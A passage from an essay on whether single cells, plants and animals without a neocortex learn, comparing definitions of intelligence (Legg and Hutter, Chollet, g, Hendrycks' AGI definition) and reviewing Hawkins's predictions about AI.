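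*Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* says that the mechanism still needs clarifying. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) have proposed a mathematical model in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*.

### Stentor learns faster the second time

The best evidence for habituation in a single cell comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long. It anchors itself to a surface and filters food from the water. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball, which protects it but prevents it from feeding. After repeated mild taps, it stops contracting.

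In 1969 the biologist David Wood reported that *Stentor* also relearns faster. After a rest, the cells contracted again when he tapped them, but they stopped sooner than the first time. Animals do this too, and the faster relearning suggests a second memory that lasts after the first has faded.

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* tested this on a much larger scale. Each cell received 60 taps, one to three minutes apart, then rested for one to five hours and received 60 more. The team analysed 100 cells in each of twelve combinations of tapping rate and rest. With one tap a minute and an hour's rest, the probability that a cell would contract halved after about 11 taps in the first series and after 36 per cent fewer in the second.

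Incomplete recovery does not fully explain why the cells relearned faster. After that hour's rest, their initial response was only about 70 per cent of its original level, so they may have started the second series partway down the same curve. One of the paper's reviewers had suspected this about earlier experiments, including the reviewer's own. The team therefore compared how fast the response was falling when it was equally strong in both series. The speeds would have matched if incomplete recovery were the whole explanation, but they differed, and the reviewer now calls the result "very strong and important". The team also found no correlation between how well a cell had recovered and how much faster it relearned, which supports the idea of two separate memories.

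The single-cell data also correct a common description of habituation. *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* (2026) writes it as a smooth curve:

response to the nth stimulus = final response + (first response − final response) × e^(−(n−1)/k)

Here k determines how many repetitions the decline takes. A curve like this roughly fits the average of many *Stentor* cells. But when tapped once a minute, most individual cells switched quite abruptly from usually contracting to seldom contracting, each after a different number of taps. The average is smooth partly because it combines cells that switched early with cells that switched late.

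In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), Deepa Rajan and colleagues looked for the chemistry behind this using two drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Such drugs tend to impair learning in animals, but *Stentor* habituated faster. Gadye explains in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* that the cell probably stores its memory by attaching chemical tags to existing proteins, so the drugs may free up resources for that. The account from the researchers' own university, UCSF (2026), emphasises that neurons use similar molecular machinery, but the similarity is only partial, since the same drugs had opposite effects on learning.

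A related species, *Stentor roeseli*, responds to persistent irritation with a series of different reactions. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported in 1906 that it first bends away, then reverses the beating of its hair-like cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. Jennings took this as a sign of learning, since "after experience the organism reacts in a more effective way than before". A later attempt to repeat the observation failed, but it used the wrong species. In 2019, Joseph Dexter and colleagues repeated the experiment with the right species, directing a stream of tiny plastic beads at the cells. The details varied from cell to cell, but milder reactions usually came before more drastic ones.

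This supports Jennings's observation more than his interpretation. Escalation alone does not show learning, since an alarm clock that rings louder every minute also escalates. To show learning, Dexter's team would have had to find that a cell, after settling down, went to the effective reaction sooner the next time it was irritated.

### Can a single cell link two events?

Associative learning is harder to demonstrate. *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* counts an association as present if the response to A after a history of A and B together differs from the response after a history of A alone. This criterion is too lenient. If B is an electric shock, it may make a cell more excitable, so that it responds more to everything, including A. A proper control group must receive A and B as often as the trained group does, but at unrelated times.

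Several experiments that seemed to show learning in paramecia, single cells covered in cilia, turned out to be misleading. In one series, a paramecium in a narrow tube got faster at escaping through the lower end, as if it had learned that swimming down brought relief. But when other researchers tested *Stentor* with the exit at the top, the cells still swam down more and more.

Gershman and colleagues therefore concentrate on the psychologist Beatrice Gelber, whose experiments in the 1950s were unusually careful. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of paramecia, which eat bacteria, and coated the wire with bacteria on every third trial. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. Cells that had encountered only clean wires showed no such increase. Gelber later found that the effect lasted at least three hours if she spaced out the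 training, but not if the trials were close together. Spaced training also has longer-lasting effects in bees and people.

The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that the wire had left bacteria behind and the cells were gathering where the food was. Gelber replied that she had stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Two other researchers then repeated her experiment successfully, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before the final test. They concluded that leftover food was responsible. The psychologist James McConnell replied that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze immediately after being shaken. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the stirring spread bacteria everywhere and so broke the link between wire and food, which also weakens conditioning in animals.

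Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning. That is too strong, because stirring should remove the effect under both their explanation and that of Gelber's critics. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by moving trained cells to a fresh dish before the test, which would leave the bacteria behind but keep any memory inside the cells.

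The evidence from shocks is no clearer. In 1979 Todd Hennessey and colleagues trained paramecia to avoid a vibration that came before an electric shock. According to Gershman and colleagues, the learning disappeared when the shocks came at random times, as associative learning should. But *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, which appears to discuss the same experiment, says the experiment did not rule out a general increase in excitability. Random timing is a sensible control for that problem, so the experiment is worth repeating today.

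Old results need repeating even when nobody has disputed them recently. McConnell, one of Gelber's few defenders, was known for conditioning flatworms, which have neurons. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports no reliable conditioning with either the historical method of pairing light with shock or more natural pairs of stimuli.

Two newer experiments are more promising. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) studied amoebae that normally crawl towards the negative side of an electric field. After the cells had been exposed to the field with an attractive chemical on the positive side, most of them crawled towards the positive side even without the chemical. In 2026 a Harvard group that included Gershman reported associative learning in *Stentor*. They gave the cells a weak tap followed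 by a strong one, and the cells at first contracted more often in response to the weak tap and then less often. Gershman told Refractor that the result surprised him because evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. Cells that first linked the taps and then habituated to both would be expected to respond this way. But strong taps alone could also make a cell temporarily more sensitive, so the comparison with unpaired taps is essential.

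*Molecular circuits* points out that networks of chemical reactions can, in theory, carry out any computation. Some cells inside animals also seem to learn on their own. A 2014 experiment described in Scientific American, on the ferret brain cells that time an eye blink, suggested that a single cell could learn the interval between a signal and the event it predicts. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues found that human cells from outside the nervous system responded more strongly to spaced chemical pulses than to the same dose given all at once.

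If such results hold up, some memory in the neocortex might be stored inside neurons rather than in the synapses, where Hawkins's theory places what a column has learned. If so, his account of how a column learns would need revision, but not necessarily his account of what it computes.

### Peas that followed a fan

Plants provide some evidence of habituation. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance. The plants folded their leaves at first and then stopped, but they still folded them when someone shook the pot.

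Gagliano makes a bolder claim, that plants can learn by association, in *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016). The team grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes, using light as the reward because seedlings grow towards it. For three days, a fan blew down one arm shortbefore a lamp came on, in the same arm for one group and in the opposite arm for another. The seedlings then reached the fork with only the fan running. The fan influenced which way the trained seedlings grew, but not the untrained ones. A simple attraction to moving air could not explain the behaviour of both trained groups.

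Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing for the effect. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel argued that the differences between the set-ups could not explain the failure to replicate. A new test should first confirm that the lamp reliably attracts untrained seedlings, because otherwise the fan would predict nothing of value to the plant.

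For now the evidence favours Markel. The larger of the two experiments found no evidence of associative learning. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of studies of associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s. The review found some positive results, but nobody had replicated any of them.

*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* argues that the dispute about plant intelligence concerns interpretation more than evidence, which is true of some cases. For example, the parasitic dodder finds its hosts by their scent, and thale cress strengthens its defences when it senses the vibrations of a chewing insect but not other vibrations. Biologists accept these facts and differ only over whether to call them cognition. But they also disagree about whether the effect reported in peas exists.

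### Thermostats and crystals

In 1979 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that even a thermostat could have beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold. The philosopher John Searle replied a year later that any theory that implies this has failed, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not.

Critics can make the same complaint about any measure of intelligence that includes bacteria. A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a set value and acts to remove the difference, but the goal of 20 degrees belongs to the person who set the dial. Similarly, chemistry fully explains the behaviour of *E. coli*, so there is no need to say that it predicts better conditions ahead. Researchers and journalists often seem uneasy about such language. *Relation between learning process and morphology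 of transport tube network* puts the slime mould's "intelligence" in quotation marks, and the title of *Physicists Discover How Slime Mold 'Makes Decisions' Without a Brain* (Cockerill, 2026) does the same for its decisions.

Adding a requirement for memory does not remove the problem, because non-living devices can meet it.

| Kind of change | Evidence in organisms without neurons | Non-living counterpart |
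|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Secure, above all in *E. coli* | A camera that adjusts its exposure |
| Habituation | Good in *Stentor* and slime moulds | A nickel-based crystal |
| Associative learning | Contested in paramecia, amoebae and peas | A circuit of organic transistors |

*Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* compares the declining response of a perovskite crystal with that of a slime mould. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* describes a circuit in which one electrical pulse stands for a bell and another for food. When the two pulses arrive close together, the connection between them strengthens, until the "bell" alone triggers the output that stands for salivation. The evidence for associative learning is therefore better for some transistors than for any single-celled organism. *Training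 Ecosystems* (2026) looks for learning in simulated ecosystems.

Critics can also argue that such a broad measure makes the objection to Hawkins's theory unfair, because he wants to explain how people and other mammals come to understand the world. A slime mould is a counterexample only if its abilities are of the same kind as theirs, and using the word "intelligence" for both does not show that they are.

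Supporters of the wide view reply that intelligence comes in degrees, so a small amount of it in a simple system is no more absurd than a small amount of mass. They hold that experiments should settle how much a system has. In Craig's interview *Michael Levin*, Levin says the idea that only brains can remember and learn is "just an assumption, not an established scientific fact", and that his group tests cells and tissues with the methods of behavioural science.

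These methods separate the thermostat from *Stentor*. An ordinary thermostat responds to a cold room the same way every time, whereas *Stentor* changes with experience and relearns faster after a rest. To class the crystal with *Stentor*, experimenters would have to show that it also relearns faster and that its habituation is specific to one stimulus. If they showed both, supporters would have to accept that the crystal learns in that limited sense, but they would not have to claim that it understands anything.

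This reply answers the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't provide a scale. Mass comes in degrees because there is one quantity to measure. The slime mould's flowing tubes, the bacterium's methyl tags and *Stentor*'s two memories involve different abilities, and no experiment so far has shown how to add them up. Levin's proposal to rank systems by the size of their largest goal would give a single scale, but only if researchers could agree on what a cell's goals are.

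Adaptation and habituation also don't meet any definition of intelligence that requires learned expectations, since neither involves expecting a particular event. Saigusa's slime moulds came closer, since they slowed down on schedule. The Harvard experiment on *Stentor* suggests a better test, which is to pair the weak tap with the strong one, then leave out the strong tap and check whether the cell does anything when it was due.

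## What a definition of general intelligence includes

Part of the dispute about the neocortex is over what the word "intelligent" means, which no experiment could settle. Two people can agree on everything a thermostat does, for example, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. The rest of the dispute is over facts about brains, which don't depend on how we define the word.

### Definitions and theories

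A definition of intelligence determines which systems count as intelligent, or how intelligent they are, while a theory explains how those systems work. If we define a clock as a device that keeps time, the theory that all clocks use a pendulum is false, because a quartz watch keeps time without one. If we instead define a clock as a device that keeps time with a pendulum, the theory becomes true by definition, and the quartz watch no longer counts as evidence against it even though it still keeps time.

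A theory of intelligence risks being true only by definition. Hawkins claims that nothing is "generally smart" without a reference frame. If this is a claim about the world, an animal that learned widely without reference frames would refute it. But if having reference frames is part of what he means by "smart", no animal could refute it, because a crow that used tools and learned rules without them would not count as smart.

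Definitions of intelligence are easily confused with theories of it, as a recent proposal shows. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares definitions based on IQ scores, problem solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction, then argues for its own. It also presents its definition as an "implementation-level definition" for the others. If this means that it explains how systems achieve what the other definitions describe, it is a theory, and experiments could show it to be false.

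Scientists sometimes put a mechanism into a definition. Chemists now define gold as the element with 79 protons in each atom, but they adopted that definition after atomic theory had explained the metal that people already called gold. The theory of cortical columns doesn't yet explain some animals that people already call intelligent, such as crows and parrots.

### Performance across many environments

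Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and robots. They collected definitions by psychologists and other experts and distilled them into one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in the set E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

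- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment. It includes the goal, because it determines which actions bring a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
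- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal Turing machine, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter borrowed the use of rewards from animal research, where experimenters rely on them because they can't tell a rat what its goal is. They could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simple environments more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58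 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

#### A worked example

If only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that collected the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others would score 0.25. An all-rounder that collected 0.6 in each would score 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244, slightly less than the specialist.

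Now suppose that we use a different reference machine, on which each environment takes 3 bits to describe.

| Complexities | Weights | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 bits | 0.25, 0.125 and 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| 3 bits each | 0.125 each | 0.125 | 0.225 |

The agents behave exactly as before, but the all-rounder now scores nearly twice as much as the specialist.

Such a change is possible because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a suitable translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program. This limit is enough for many purposes in mathematics, but the ranking can still change, as it did in the example, where no complexity changed by more than two bits.

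#### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large if the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which that agent scores almost as well as the best possible agent.

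The proof relies on a hostile environment that behaves normally and gives some reward as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent acts, all rewards stop forever. If we choose a machine on which this environment has a very short description, the environment dominates the total, and any agent that acts loses almost all of it.

AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible intelligence score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent it.

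They call the machines in their proofs "unnatural", and their objection would be much weaker if someone could say which machines are natural, but nobody has yet done so. One could require that the machine be easy to translate into some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Still, nothing in the three-environment example is contrived. When two agents are closely matched, as a crow and a monkey might be, small differences between reasonable machines could decide which ranks higher.

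Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few at or below that level. Any measure that adds up infinitely many results to a finite total will have a similar imbalance, so the question is whether simple environments should carry most of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify this weighting.

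#### What the measure ignores

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and many people feel that such a machine would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, they would not care what was inside. This makes their definition a neutral starting point for a dispute about the neocortex.

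Legg and Hutter's definition also favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it fails at everything except chess. They rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. A bee does at least that much, so it should also outrank Deep Blue.

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's intelligence score for a bee or anything else, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. They defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. Mathematicians therefore define randomness as an ideal and accept that tests can only approximate it. This is a good defence of the definition, but it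 gives us no way to compare real animals.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that designers can make a system perform well without making it intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. For example, the company OpenAI trained a program on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

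Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Schematically, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives as it learns. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system can't get from its starting state or from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Value is how much the person measuring intelligence cares about the task. The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a stated range of tasks.

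Suppose two animals reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 of experience, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 0.8, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The first animal counts as twice as intelligent because it reached the same skill with less experience.

Chollet's formula gives the slime mould in the maze a score of zero, however short a route it finds. The slime mould's inherited rule for adjusting its tubes already contains the whole solution, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. The thermostat scores zero for the same reason.

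#### Where Chollet differs from Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter argue against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But Chollet measures efficiency relative to information, not neurons or energy, so this argument does not apply to his definition. Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's own measure, because an agent that learns sooner collects more reward.

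Legg and Hutter's definition differs from Chollet's mainly in giving full credit for inherited knowledge. An animal that hatched with a perfect response to every situation would be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but not intelligent at all by Chollet's.

Chollet's formula gives little credit for knowledge a person already has, which may be a mistake. An elderly engineer who learns slowly but can solve hard problems with a lifetime's knowledge seems intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, though it says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet says he wants a useful definition and accepts that others may be valid.

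Chollet also rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds. He thinks people are far more specialised than they notice. They are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and fail in four. Because no system is good at everything, Chollet argues that anyone measuring intelligence must state the range of tasks being measured, and he chooses the tasks that matter to humans.

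Nobody can apply the full formula to an animal, because it relies on the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's measure and nobody knows how much of a solution a crow is born with. Researchers can still count how many trials different species need to learn a new task. Chollet suggests building tests on a few innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, which he says humans largely share with their non-human relatives. Such tests would be fairer to a crow than tests that require language.

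### A common factor behind many abilities

Psychologists, however, usually use "general intelligence" to mean *g*, a single factor underlying performance on different mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed it in the early twentieth century to explain his observation that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It accounts for around 40 per cent of the differences between people in test results.

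To interpret such percentages, it helps to know how correlations produce them. In the simplest case, where every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the largest common component of n tests accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

When ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.33, the largest component accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in scores. With five uncorrelated tests it still accounts for 20 per cent, because the largest component always accounts for at least one test's share of the variance. Chance correlations in a small sample raise the figure further.

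#### The evidence from animals

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the search for a similar factor in other species. The best evidence comes from mice, which researchers often test on a set of five learning tasks. The factor generally accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the differences in performance between mice.

| Animals | Tasks | Share explained by the common factor |
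|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% |
| 68 border collies | 6 | 17% |
| 21 bowerbirds | 6 | 27.5% |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% |

The studies used different statistical methods, so these figures cannot be used to rank species. The bird samples are also very small, and with six unrelated tasks the formula gives 17 per cent even before chance raises the figure, so the bird results are suggestive at best.

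The choice of tasks matters too. One study gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children physical and social problems and found no single factor in either group. A later study of 99 chimpanzees used most of the same problems and found one. If a set of tests can fail to detect general intelligence in human children, a negative result for crows would be weak evidence that they lack it.

Burkart and colleagues also looked at differences between species. In a comparison of 62 primate species, one factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in innovation, tool use, social learning and two other kinds of behaviour. Studies that compared individuals from several species at once found no such factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that those studies had too few species and too much noise to detect one.

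*"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), a reply to the review, criticizes it for relying too heavily on mammals. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that most bird species tested so far show a factor like the one in mice and humans, except song sparrows, whose results needed two factors. If the bird results hold up, an animal can have a common factor without a neocortex, so the human *g* is not special evidence that cortical columns share an algorithm.

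#### What a common factor means

Even a solid common factor may not be general intelligence. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a related objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

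A common factor in test scores may not be general intelligence. Suppose a hundred thermostats have batteries of different ages. Those with weak batteries will read the temperature less accurately, respond later and fail more often to switch on the heating. Scores on these three tests will correlate, and a statistician will find a common factor, which is battery charge. In animals, the common factor might be health, attention or, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* suggests, the speed of associative learning.

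It would also be a mistake to infer from the absence of a common factor that people lack general intelligence. If a hundred people were all equally brilliant at everything, their scores would not differ, so there would be no common factor to find. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that this factor, *g*, describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is.

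Burkart and colleagues recognize that the factor needs further support, and they have some from mice. Mice that score high on it are also better at finding efficient ways to search a complicated maze and at working out what a new item means by ruling out the familiar ones. Training a mouse's working memory raises its score on the factor. These results make it less likely that the factor reflects something as simple as health. They show that abilities vary together in mice, but not whether a mouse's intelligence is more general than a crow's.

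### Likeness to human abilities

AI researchers often define their goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by comparison with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence.

This definition gives a score based on ten areas, each worth 10 per cent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The areas come from a theory that psychologists built on more than a century of human test results, so the definition is partly based on the human *g*. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for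 storing long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch off the list because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system would therefore get no points for recognising a coffee cup by touch, the ability that Hawkins's theory explains in most detail.

Two papers from 2026 reject human-based definitions altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. It adds that people are not general in any formal sense, since they are good at the tasks their surroundings and culture have prepared them for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that a definition cannot be called general if its only goal is humanity.

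Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this criticism by using a well-educated adult as the standard, but an adult who never went to school would then lose all the points for reading and writing and many of those for mathematics and general knowledge. That person has the same kind of neocortex as a professor and could have learned the same things. The score measures what a system can do now, whereas a theory of the neocortex is meant to explain how people become able to do it.

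### The definitions applied to four systems

The table applies each definition to a crow, a bee, a slime mould and a thermostat. "Estimate" marks entries where nobody can take the measurement in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition for AI, so its column extends the definition beyond AI.

| | Performance across environments | Efficiency at learning | Common factor | Likeness to human abilities |
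|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Estimate: probably above a bee | Estimate: high on some tasks | Measurable in a group, but not for one crow | Estimate: low, with nothing for reading |
| Bee | Estimate: above Deep Blue | Estimate: moderate | Measurable in a group, but not for one bee | Estimate: very low |
| Slime mould | Estimate: low | Zero for the maze; estimate for habituation: slight | Hard to measure, because there are few different tasks to give | Zero or nearly |
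| Thermostat | Estimate: very low, but above zero | Zero | Measurable in a group, but may reflect battery charge | Zero or nearly |

The thermostat's score in the first column is above zero because some environments reward every agent, whatever it does. Legg and Hutter's definition can therefore only rank things by intelligence, not divide them into intelligent and unintelligent ones.

Whether a slime mould is intelligent at all depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter would give it a low score for finding food in a maze, and Chollet would give it no credit, even if they agreed completely about how its body works.

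Three of the four definitions rank a crow clearly above a thermostat, and none of those three mentions a neocortex. The fourth, a common factor, can't compare the two. Anyone who denies that crows are intelligent would have to raise the threshold or add a requirement about the mechanism.

### Do human-based definitions beg the question?

Hendrycks and colleagues define intelligence by human abilities but assume nothing about brains, so a machine without cortical columns could score 100 per cent under their definition. The definition therefore does not beg the question in the strict sense, although critics complain that defining intelligence this way guarantees the finding that the human kind of brain produces it.

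The charge is fairer for animals, because the tasks are ones that humans do well and a low score may only show that an animal isn't human. Chimpanzees have a neocortex and crows do not, but neither can read or do algebra, and both would score badly. The lack of a neocortex so can't be the main reason for the crow's low score. Anyone who used the score to show that a neocortex is necessary would mostly be measuring the effects of language and school.

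Barton and Barrett think there is a more basic problem than the choice of tasks. They point to a standard test of whether babies understand that a hidden object still exists. Babies who fail it can pass if experimenters attach weights to their arms during part of the test. If the test measured only what babies understand, the weights should make no difference. Barton and Barrett conclude that tests of this kind can't separate what an animal knows from how its body works. They accept that very different species can behave intelligently, but warn against assuming that these species use similar processes to do so.

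This is a good reason to keep mechanisms out of the definition, but a weaker reason to stop comparing species, because experimenters can let each animal use its own senses and movements, as Giurfa did with bees.

Critics can't avoid this problem by choosing a definition that leaves humans out, because every overall score depends on how much each task counts. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten areas equal weight, and Chollet asks whoever is measuring to assign the values. Researchers who look for *g* decide which tests to include. Legg and Hutter use a formula to set the weights, but Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine in that formula can determine which agent scores highest. Readers can at least see easily which abilities a human-based definition favors.

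### Can a definition be too wide?

Defenders of human-based definitions can reply that the widest definitions no longer address the original question. People wanted to know how a child can learn a language, then chess, then physics, and a definition that includes bacteria may be no help in answering that.

This objection is strong against definitions based on survival, such as Lyon's, which covers every living thing. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the test of an animal's intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Lyon doesn't use survival to rank organisms, but without some other scale, we can't use her definition to identify what a child has that a bacterium lacks.

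Legg and Hutter's own definition works better because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree. A thermostat's tiny score isn't a problem if a child's is far higher, but they can't guarantee that it would be. They point out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning programs. If a simple program did outscore a child who was learning to speak, most of us would conclude that the measure was wrong, not that the program was more intelligent. We would then be using human abilities to judge a definition that was meant not to depend on them.

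Chollet's approach seems the most useful of the four for the argument about the neocortex. It specifies no mechanism, so it leaves open whether intelligence requires a neocortex. It doesn't count built-in abilities as intelligence, which excludes the thermostat and the slime mould's maze-solving without a special rule against simple organisms. Chollet chooses human tasks, but someone else could choose tasks that crows, apes and children can all attempt, then compare how quickly each learns them.

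A better definition would still not tell us whether Lind's simulations explain how ravens chose their tools, or whether Gelber's paramecia learned about the wire or gathered where she had left food. Recordings from a crow's brain could show whether the crow represents locations on an object, and the result would not depend on whether we called it intelligent.

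## Machines built without cortical columns

Hawkins offers his theory as a guide to building intelligent machines, and he has long predicted that engineers who ignore the brain will get stuck. Large neural networks test that prediction because they have no cortical columns and nobody designed reference frames into them.

### What Hawkins expected

In 2004 Hawkins and Blakeslee wrote that a three-year-old still understood language better than any computer, and that even a mouse had better vision. Hawkins expected programmers to keep failing as long as they ignored the differences between computers and brains. He agreed with Searle, who had imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Hawkins thought conventional programs also followed rules without understanding.

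Neural networks learned from examples, but most of those Hawkins met in the 1980s had only three rows of simple units. They turned one fixed pattern into another, kept no record of the previous input, and sent signals only forwards after training. Hawkins compared them to an amplifier made from three transistors. Engineers can use such an amplifier to build a radio, but they can't learn from it how a computer works, even though a computer is also made of transistors. He concluded that engineers could build intelligent machines only by borrowing from the neocortex.

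By 2021 a program built with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go. In the chapter "Why There Is No 'I' in AI" of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins described such results as impressive but denied that they led towards general intelligence. His main complaint was that each network could do only one thing. A Go program could not drive a car, and engineers who wanted a network to recognise one more kind of object had to retrain it from the beginning.

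Hawkins also argued that these networks contained no knowledge. A network that labels a photograph "cat" has only matched it to earlier photographs with that label, and doesn't know that cats have lungs. People have an internal model of a stapler, so they can imagine pressing the top and work out what would happen. Some language networks could already write a convincing paragraph, and Hawkins noted that researchers disagreed about whether these networks knew anything or just imitated the statistics of text.

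The chapter sets four minimum requirements for an intelligent machine. It must learn continuously, learn through movement, hold many models of the same thing, and store its knowledge in reference frames. It does not have to be made of living cells.

### How the predictions fared

| Expectation | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will keep failing at speech, vision and driving unless it learns from the brain (2004) | Failed; by 2021 Hawkins credited deep learning with impressive results in all three |
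| To converse like a person on every subject, a machine needs most of a person's experiences and emotions (2004) | Failed, by many measures |
| Machines that surpass people in mathematics and physics will be far easier to build than humanlike robots (2004) | Looks right for mathematics, but engineers used a method he had rejected |
| A neural network can do only one thing (2021) | Failed |
| A network cannot go on learning once in use (2021) | Still mostly true |
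| Most networks have nothing like a reference frame (2021) | Unsettled |

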